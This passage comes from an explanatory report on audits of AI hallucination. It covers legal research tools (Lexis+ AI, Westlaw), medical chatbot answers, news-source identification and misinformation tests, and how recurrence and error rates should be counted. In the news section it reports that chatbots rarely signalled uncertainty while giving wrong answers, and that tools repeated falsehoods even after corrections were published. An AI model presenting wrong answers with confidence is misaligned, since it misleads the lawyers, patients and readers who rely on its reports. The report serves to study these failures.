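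Researchers can't combine rates from different studies into one ranking because the studies count different things. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had an average rate of 30.2 percent on HalluHard, close to the 31.4 percent that Ren and colleagues found, but this doesn't mean that the models were equally reliable. HalluHard uses difficult questions and mostly counts cited claims that fail a strict check. Ren and colleagues counted whole replies, including irrelevant ones, from 2023 models answering ordinary users.

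### Reporting recurrence

An audit can report both prevalence, which is how common fabrications are overall, and recurrence, which is how often the same fabrication reappears across runs. A recurrence figure should come with the number of runs, the rule for deciding that two fabrications are the same, and an uncertainty interval.

Masimov and colleagues counted two claims as different if any number in them differed. With this rule and seven manual corrections, they grouped 606 flags into 160 distinct claims. They had run every question three times and checked each answer with four retrieval methods, so one claim could receive up to 12 flags. The rule prevents different doses from counting as the same error, but it may also split one fabrication into several, for example if an invented study is dated 2023 in one run and 2024 in another.

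Of the confirmed errors that the checker caught for each retrieval method, it flagged only about 12 percent in all three runs. This isn't a recurrence rate, because each run produced both a new answer and new verdicts. An error could have appeared in all three answers even if the checker caught it only once. To measure recurrence, researchers would have to search every answer for each confirmed error.

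The Wilson interval, which both Churilov and Sadi and colleagues use for their rates, works well with small numbers of runs. If a fabrication appears in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95 percent interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

If a fabrication appears in three out of three runs, the interval for how often it appears is 44 to 100 percent, so three runs are weak evidence that it appears almost every time. If it appears in ten out of ten, the lower limit rises to 72 percent.

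Suppose the 100 answers in the earlier example came from running five prompts 20 times each with search on, and 20 of the answers contained false claims. The researchers could report that 5 percent of claims were false, that 20 percent of answers contained at least one false claim, and that the invented Keller study appeared in 8 of the 20 runs of one prompt, a recurrence rate of 40 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 22 to 61 percent). The interval assumes independent runs, so it would be too narrow if all 20 runs received the same search results.

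## What audits have found in law, medicine and news

Lawyers, patients and news readers mostly use finished products, whose makers choose the search engine, the documents and the model's instructions. Auditors have tested such products in all three fields. The errors they report differ in type and number, partly because the auditors gave the products different tasks.

### Law: real cases described wrongly

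Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which dominate legal research in the United States, began selling AI research tools in late 2023. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed in February 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither company backed its claim with data.

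Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running any, so they could not later favor the ones that produced errors. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that draws only on articles by the company's lawyers. All three tools retrieve documents from their owners' collections instead of the open web.

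The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal, did not address the question or gave no source for its key points. A fourth scorer, who had not seen the first three scorers' labels, gave the same label on 85.4 percent of a sample of 48 answers, for a kappa of 0.77.

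| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

The last column, calculated from the others, changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it seldom gave a complete answer. GPT-4, which answered the same questions without any documents, hallucinated 43 percent of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools hallucinated less often than that overall, but when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, Magesh and colleagues found them not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

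The gap in error rates between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool is too large to be chance. With 202 questions, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 12 to 23 percent for Lexis and 27 to 40 percent for Westlaw. Length may explain part of the gap, since one false statement is enough to fail an answer, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words while Lexis's averaged 219. If errors were equally likely at every word, lengthening the Lexis answers to 350 words would raise their error rate from 17 to about 26 percent, closing roughly half the gap.

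Most of the published examples cite real cases. In response to a question about a borrower who obtains a loan by fraud, Westlaw's tool stated that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money. It cited *Robers v. United States*, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. The property that has to be returned is the money the bank lent, and receiving the collateral doesn't count as returning any of it. Because the case exists, the citation is correct and the subject matches, a checker that only looked up the case would accept the answer, and a lawyer who skimmed the opening pages might too.

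Other errors came from mistaking who was speaking or which court had final authority. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. It also wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as good law and cited the very decision that overturned it. These mistakes are hard to catch by the usual method of comparing a claim with a passage, because the passage may contain nearly the same words and the evaluator would have to recognize that the sentence reports a losing argument.

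Outright invention was less common. In one case, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The claim seems to have come from a 1996 court decision that the tool had retrieved.

The tools display the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could suggest causes for the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. These shares are estimates because the categories overlap and the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model. They still suggest that better retrieval would help Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

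Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had no source to check and no warning that the case had been overruled. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law.

The companies' claims depended partly on what they meant by hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis's promise holds in the narrow sense that its links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would never hallucinate.

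These rates describe products as they were in spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (April 2026) advised treating the study with caution because it tested what appear to be older versions. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing while they worked. They also chose difficult questions and don't offer their rates as estimates for everyday legal work. In HalluHard's February 2026 tests, general-purpose models failed on about a third of cited legal claims even with web search. That suggests the problem outlasted GPT-4 but doesn't show how the commercial tools perform now.

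### Medicine: unsound advice and unsupported statements

Medical audits may test whether the advice is sound, whether the cited pages support it, or both. An audit in the journal *BMJ Open* mainly tested soundness, examining the accuracy, references and readability of chatbots' answers. It found half of the answers problematic, according to BMJ Group's announcement, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (April 2026). An answer can be problematic without containing anything invented, for example if it leaves out a warning or gives a disputed treatment the same weight as an established one.

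Between 30 and 50 percent of individual statements in medical answers may lack adequate support from their sources, according to 2025 research by Wu and colleagues cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). HalluHard's rates for medical claims with search on cover about the same range, though the hand check of its judge did not include medicine.

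The two kinds of result are consistent only if many unsupported statements are harmless. If each answer contained eight statements, each with a 30 percent chance of lacking support, about 94 percent of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.7⁸). That is far more than the half that were rated problematic in the *BMJ Open* audit. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different systems and questions, but it agrees with the exact-quote test on clinical guidelines, where the evidence missing from a quote was often elsewhere in the supplied text. In medicine, statements counted as unsupported often seem to be badly cited or slightly overstated.

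An answer supported by the page it cites can still be dangerous if that page is unreliable, as the bixonimania papers showed. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 real questions, of which 175 were about health, 257 about politics and 280 about the environment. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, classified about 16 percent of the distinct pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

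That is less than half the share that Druck and Smith found among pages ChatGPT cited for marketing-related questions. Some of the gap may come from the studies' different detectors, but commercial subjects probably also attract more automated publishing. Neither study checked whether the AI-written pages were false. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite 2026 press reports that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading health advice, which is more direct evidence of harm than the fact that AI wrote a cited page.

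### News: can a chatbot find the article?

In the simplest news audit, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked eight AI search tools to identify the sources of news excerpts. They ran the audit in February 2025 and published the results that March as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They copied an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers, then asked the tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Every excerpt was easy to trace, since pasting it into Google brought up the original among the first three results.

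The researchers tested ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok 2, Grok 3 and Gemini, all with live search. They checked by hand whether each of the 1,600 answers gave the right article, publisher and URL. More than 60 percent were wrong at least in part. Perplexity did best, with 37 percent wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94 percent wrong.

Many of these were simple citation errors. Grok 3 could have given 200 correct links, but 154 of its links led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the right article. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar had the correct address for every article, so unlike Rao and colleagues, they didn't have to guess whether a dead link had ever worked. DeepSeek credited 115 of the 200 excerpts to the wrong source. A newspaper's agreement with an AI company did not guarantee accuracy. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner has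 a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it.

The tools rarely reported that they couldn't find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and signaled uncertainty in only 15 answers. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts, and also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

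OpenAI and Microsoft replied without addressing the specific findings. OpenAI described its work with publishers and promised to keep improving search. Microsoft wrote that it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, and in those cases the researchers expected the tools to decline to answer.

The audit is a useful early baseline, but all eight products have since changed, and few people use a chatbot to find the source of a paragraph they already have. Columbia Journalism Review also cautions that the researchers submitted each excerpt to each tool only once, and that repeating the test would probably have produced different outputs. The audit therefore doesn't show whether a tool invented a broken link only once or would have given the same link to everybody.

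### The 45 percent figure

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a larger study of chatbots' answers about the news. Public media organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, gave the chatbots access to their content and examined the answers. About 45 percent of the answers contained errors, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*.

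"Errors" is a loose summary. Tech Brew (2025) describes the measure as the share of answers with significant issues, which include poor sourcing:

| Assistant | Answers with a significant issue | Answers with a sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four rates in the first column average 45 percent, the headline figure, but the average without Gemini is 34 percent. Sourcing problems account for much of Gemini's rate, and that category includes answers that gave no source at all. An entirely true answer could therefore count against a chatbot. Magesh and colleagues would have classified the same answer as incomplete.

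Other errors were substantive. Perplexity generated the false claim that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where no law regulates it. This resembles the premise denial that Thakur and colleagues saw in questions about *Minecraft*. The model may have treated the absence of a law permitting surrogacy as a ban, but the published example doesn't show which pages it had retrieved.

### When search finds a different story

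Suzgun and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, tried to find out where such errors begin. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Six models then answered the questions with web search on. The events were too recent for any model to have learned about them in training. Software scored the 12,600 answers.

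The researchers also took a smaller set of English questions and changed one detail in each to make the premise false. They recorded whether the final answer was correct and, separately, whether the model had detected the false detail.

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
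| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The ordinary scores are much better than the earlier news audits would suggest, but it helped that the models could choose from five answer options. In a one-day test that April, accuracy was 86.9 percent with options and about 71 percent when the models had to write their own answers.

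Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 percent, the search had found nothing adequate. In another 32.7 percent, it had found a page on the right subject with different details, which Suzgun and colleagues call source divergence. Together these make up 71.5 percent of the errors. Models misread a correct page in only 3.3 percent. They overrode the evidence with their own beliefs in 8.2 percent overall, and in 21.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

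Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question, based on a BBC Hindi article, about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The article gave 7 percent. A model instead found an English-language industry site with the widely repeated figure of 10 to 12 percent, and it answered 10. It read that source correctly and invented nothing. Such substitutions help explain why accuracy was 79.3 percent on Hindi questions and at least 88.9 percent in every other language tested. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

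The finding that retrieval causes most errors is plausible but depends on the study's design. Every question came from a BBC article, and the BBC tries to keep AI companies from collecting its pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited the BBC and GPT-5 did so in 0.2 percent of answers, while Grok 4 did so in 28.5 percent. Some of the retrieval failures may be due more to the publisher's restrictions than to a poor search engine. Some of the divergent answers may also have been true for another year or another way of counting. Retrieval is still the largest cause if all divergent answers are left out, with failed searches accounting for 58 percent of the remaining errors (581 of 1,007).

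The classification is less certain than the accuracy scores, because the three judges all agreed on the cause of only 54.5 percent of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues also acknowledge that the model partly controls the choice of search terms and sources, so it may have contributed to errors labeled "retrieval". But another kind of test supports their conclusion. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, chatbots judged political claims much better when researchers gave them summaries from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

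Suzgun and colleagues also report that similar wrong substitutions appeared in answers from all four companies' models, which they attribute to shared weaknesses in searching across languages. If several search engines rank the same English page first, several models will give the same wrong figure even if training didn't bias them toward it. The question format also encourages agreement, because the wrong options included plausible near misses. A model that found the 10 to 12 percent figure, for example, had little choice but to select 10. Each model answered each question only once, so the results can't show whether a model would repeat its error if asked again.

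### The same falsehood before and after a correction

Other news audits test whether chatbots repeat claims already known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs such tests regularly. In August 2025, chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of answers on average, double the rate of a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots gaining access to the web and answering questions they used to decline. Euronews (2025) reports rates of 10 percent for Claude, 17 percent for Gemini, 40 percent for ChatGPT and 46 percent for Perplexity, which had repeated none of the false claims in 2024.

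A newer test gave better results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes 30 questions that the American broadcaster NPR developed with NewsGuard researchers, based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than ordinary search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions, so the improvement may be partly due to which stories the testers chose.

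Neither test followed individual falsehoods over time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closer. For five months, its staff asked several chatbots about the fake images, mislabeled videos and false claims they were investigating, once before publishing a fact check and again afterward. In an August article, Full Fact (2026) lists 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro).

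Some models repeated errors after corrections were published. Four models initially accepted as real a fake image of Earth supposedly taken during the Artemis II moon mission, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still did after the correction. Four models dated a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the mistake once the correction was online. Three accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Grok continued to do so. Gemini 3.1 Pro also continued to describe real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

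For the Artemis image, the march and the human chain together, Full Fact lists 11 errors by named models before the fact checks were published and 4 afterward. These numbers are too small to establish that the fact checks helped, or that they did not always reach the models. Many of the questions had only two plausible answers, real or fake, and a model that guessed at random between them would repeat a wrong verdict half the time, which is more often than 4 in 11. Because the comparison starts with errors, some would also have disappeared on a second try even without the fact checks.

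Agreement between the chatbots is also weak evidence of a shared fabrication, because four models that call the same image real have accepted a falsehood that somebody else made. When models had to supply the details themselves, their errors could differ. Grok identified a video of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as a city council meeting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as a particular parish council meeting from December 2020 that had gone viral. Both answers were wrong, and Gemini's could not have been predicted from Grok's.

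Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* has since used a design better suited to measuring recurrence. Staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. The errors that did recur were presenting outdated policies and figures as current, and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Those errors probably come from real pages, which a search could easily find again the next day.

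### Do the fields really differ?

In the legal audit, the most common error was citing a real case that doesn't support the claim. In medicine, it seems to be making a statement that goes beyond its source. Findings differ across the news audits. The Tow Center found wrong articles and broken links, while the EBU and BBC found missing or faulty sourcing and errors of fact. Suzgun and colleagues found answers that accurately reported the wrong page. Much of this variation across audits comes from differences in what each one could detect.

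| Audit | Task | What counted as an error | What the design would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answer a legal question with citations | A false statement or an unsupportive citation | Invented cases, because the tools link to their own libraries |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Identify the source of an excerpt | A wrong article, publisher or address | Claims that a correctly cited article doesn't support |
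| Suzgun and colleagues | Choose one of five answers | Any answer that differed from the BBC article | Invented details and false citations in a written answer |
| Full Fact | Judge a claim, image or video | A false verdict or false detail | How often chatbots err on ordinary questions |

An audit's definition of failure can affect the rate it reports as much as the field it covers. If Magesh and colleagues had counted incomplete answers as failures, which is closer to how the EBU and BBC treated answers without sources, the rate would have risen from 17 to 35 percent for Lexis+ AI and from 33 to 58 percent for Westlaw.

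HalluHard partly avoids this problem because it applied the same rules to law and medicine. With search on, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in law than in medicine, while GPT-5.2-thinking did clearly worse in medicine.

Questions with false premises show the same difficulty. The legal tools handled them better than any other kind of question, and Magesh and colleagues attributed at most 6 percent of any tool's hallucinations to a tendency to agree with the user. In the news study, GPT-5 missed 64 percent of false premises. The questions were too different for these results to show that legal tools are better at resisting a user's mistakes. One legal question asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels. One news question credited a real figure of 53 percent to the wrong think tank. A model can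 reject the first premise from general knowledge, but to reject the second it has to find the right article and identify the figure's source.
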